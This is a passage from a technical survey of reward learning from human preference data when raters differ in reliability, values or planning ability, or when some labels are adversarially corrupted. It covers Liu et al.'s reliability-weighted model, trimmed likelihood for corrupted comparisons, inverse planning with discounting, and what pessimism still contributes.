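Purely random inconsistency would average out, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. These results don't show that the consistent raters are right, or that removing the others would improve a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

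### Raters who differ in reliability or values

Some methods relax the assumption that all raters choose in the same way. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep one shared reward but give each rater a reliability s(x), which depends on traits x such as age, education and experience with language models. The probability of preferring a to b becomes

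σ(s(x) · (r(a) − r(b))).

If response a's reward is 0.405 higher than the other response's, raters with reliability 2 prefer it 69% of the time and raters with reliability 1 prefer it 60% of the time. Raters with reliability 0 choose at random, and those with reliability −1 prefer the worse response 60% of the time.

The method fits the reward and the reliabilities by improving each in turn. It then computes a lower bound for each response's reward, and pessimistic best-of-n picks the response with the highest bound. The expected loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

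This bound is asymptotic, so its stated confidence level is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. In small simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time. Estimating the reliabilities can widen the intervals. The theory also requires starting values close to the truth and comparisons that test every direction of the features, which is more than the linear method of Zhu and colleagues requires.

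Liu and colleagues fitted their model to 42,306 comparisons derived from PRISM and used it to choose among up to 128 responses to each of 805 prompts. A separate reward model scored the choices. In ordinary best-of-n, choosing by the lower bound instead of the estimate raised the average score by 0.7% to 2.2%. The lower bound did better in 17 of 20 cases, which covered four versions of best-of-n and five numbers of responses. But between 40 and 128 responses, best-of-n scores fell by about 17% with either the estimate or the lower bound, so the bound did not prevent overoptimization. The estimate and the bound came from the same fitted reward, so the test doesn't show whether modelling reliability helped.

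The model can account for carelessness, and even consistently perverse choices, if the recorded traits predict them. This dependence on traits may be a serious limitation, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' inconsistency. A rater's reliability can also change during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how such changes could distort labels, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that tired raters may default to the longer answer.

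A bias that all raters share becomes part of the fitted reward. When groups of raters disagree, the comparisons alone can't show which group is right, because reversing the signs of the reward and of all the raters' reliabilities leaves every choice probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues determine the sign by fixing the weight of one trait in advance.

A shared reward also doesn't allow for people who want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify hidden types of rater, but rankings of three or more can make this possible. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each person compares only one pair, the raters split evenly on every pair, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Complete rankings would distinguish these two groups from indifferent raters,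 because nobody in either group ranks B first.

Raters with different values may also misreport their preferences to influence the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by fitting a separate reward for each rater and choosing a policy by a pessimistic estimate of its median value across raters. This limits the influence of a few extreme raters, but a bias shared by most raters still moves the median. With k raters, n comparisons and d features, the loss is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term shrinks only with more raters. The method assumes linear rewards and Bradley–Terry choices.

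### Corrupted labels

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, limit the number of bad labels but assume nothing about their cause. They let an adversary inspect the dataset and change up to a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way, including the recorded trajectories. They assume the other labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

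Their method fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. It repeatedly sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons that the current fit makes least probable, then refits to the rest. When the data cover only some directions, it plans for the worst reward in a confidence set, as FREEHAND does, but gives the set extra slack proportional to ε.

More data can't eliminate all of the possible loss. The part that remains is roughly proportional to ε if the comparisons cover every direction of the features, and to ε^(1/4) if they cover only the target policy well. An additional coverage condition improves the second rate to √ε. For ε = 1%, these factors are 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1, and each is multiplied by terms that grow with the number of steps and features.

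The ε^(1/4) version also requires a lot of computation. For a one-step task with d features, it calls a separate offline learning algorithm about d⁵/ε³ times. With ten features and ε = 1%, that is 100 billion calls, ignoring constants and logarithms. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this work to several agents.

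Trimming suits a small number of flipped labels, careless or malicious, that contradict a clear pattern in the rest. It can make a widespread bias worse. In the 60% example, the bias is equivalent to corrupting 20% of the labels. If the method sets aside the 200 of 1,000 comparisons that fit worst, all 200 are votes for the correct answer, because those are in the minority. The remaining votes favour the wrong answer by 600 to 200, and the wrong answer's estimated advantage rises from 0.405 to 1.10.

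### Recorded actions of an imperfect planner

People's actions can also reveal what they want, but people plan imperfectly. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, learn from one person's recorded actions instead of comparisons. They assume that in state s the person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state).

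The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a more short-sighted person. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now, and another gives nothing now but leads to a state worth 2. With γ = 0.3, the person values these actions at 1 and 0.6, and 60% of the time takes the immediate reward, even though it is worth less in the long run. An analyst who assumed γ = 1 would conclude that the person really prefers the immediate reward.

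The method first estimates Q from how often the person takes each action, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to recover the reward. It plans with the full value of the future, and does so pessimistically, penalizing poorly covered actions as the margin does in the linear theory.

The loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is now the number of recorded trajectories, and the data need to cover only the best policy. However, for a task with H steps, the bound includes an extra factor of e^H times the number of actions. For ten steps, e^H is about 22,000. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce this factor.

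This approach can account for random slips and short-sightedness if γ is known. It can't correct a person's false beliefs about what an action leads to. If the person consistently pursues something harmful, the method learns it as part of the reward.

### What pessimism still contributes

These problems are not a reason to prefer the greedy policy, because it relies on the same comparisons. Pessimism was designed to handle sampling error, and it still reduces the harm from sampling error when raters are biased. In the 60% example with 20 comparisons, pessimism lowers the chance of picking the wrong answer from 76% to 25%. The two policies become equally bad only when there is enough data to make sampling error negligible.

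A richer model of raters could include their biases, so the existing statistical tools are arguably sufficient. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions are available, but object that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from a real preference that depends on wording. A richer model also needs evidence to separate bias from quality.

If such evidence limits the possible bias, a researcher can subtract that limit from the reward estimate, along with the usual margin. In the 60% example, subtracting 0.81 lowers the bound after 1,000 comparisons from 0.30 to −0.51, which is below the true advantage of −0.405. However, any new response would then have to win more than 69% of its comparisons against the baseline to be chosen, no matter how many comparisons there were. The limit has to come from a source other than these comparisons, such as questions with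 known answers, where researchers can measure how often people prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one.
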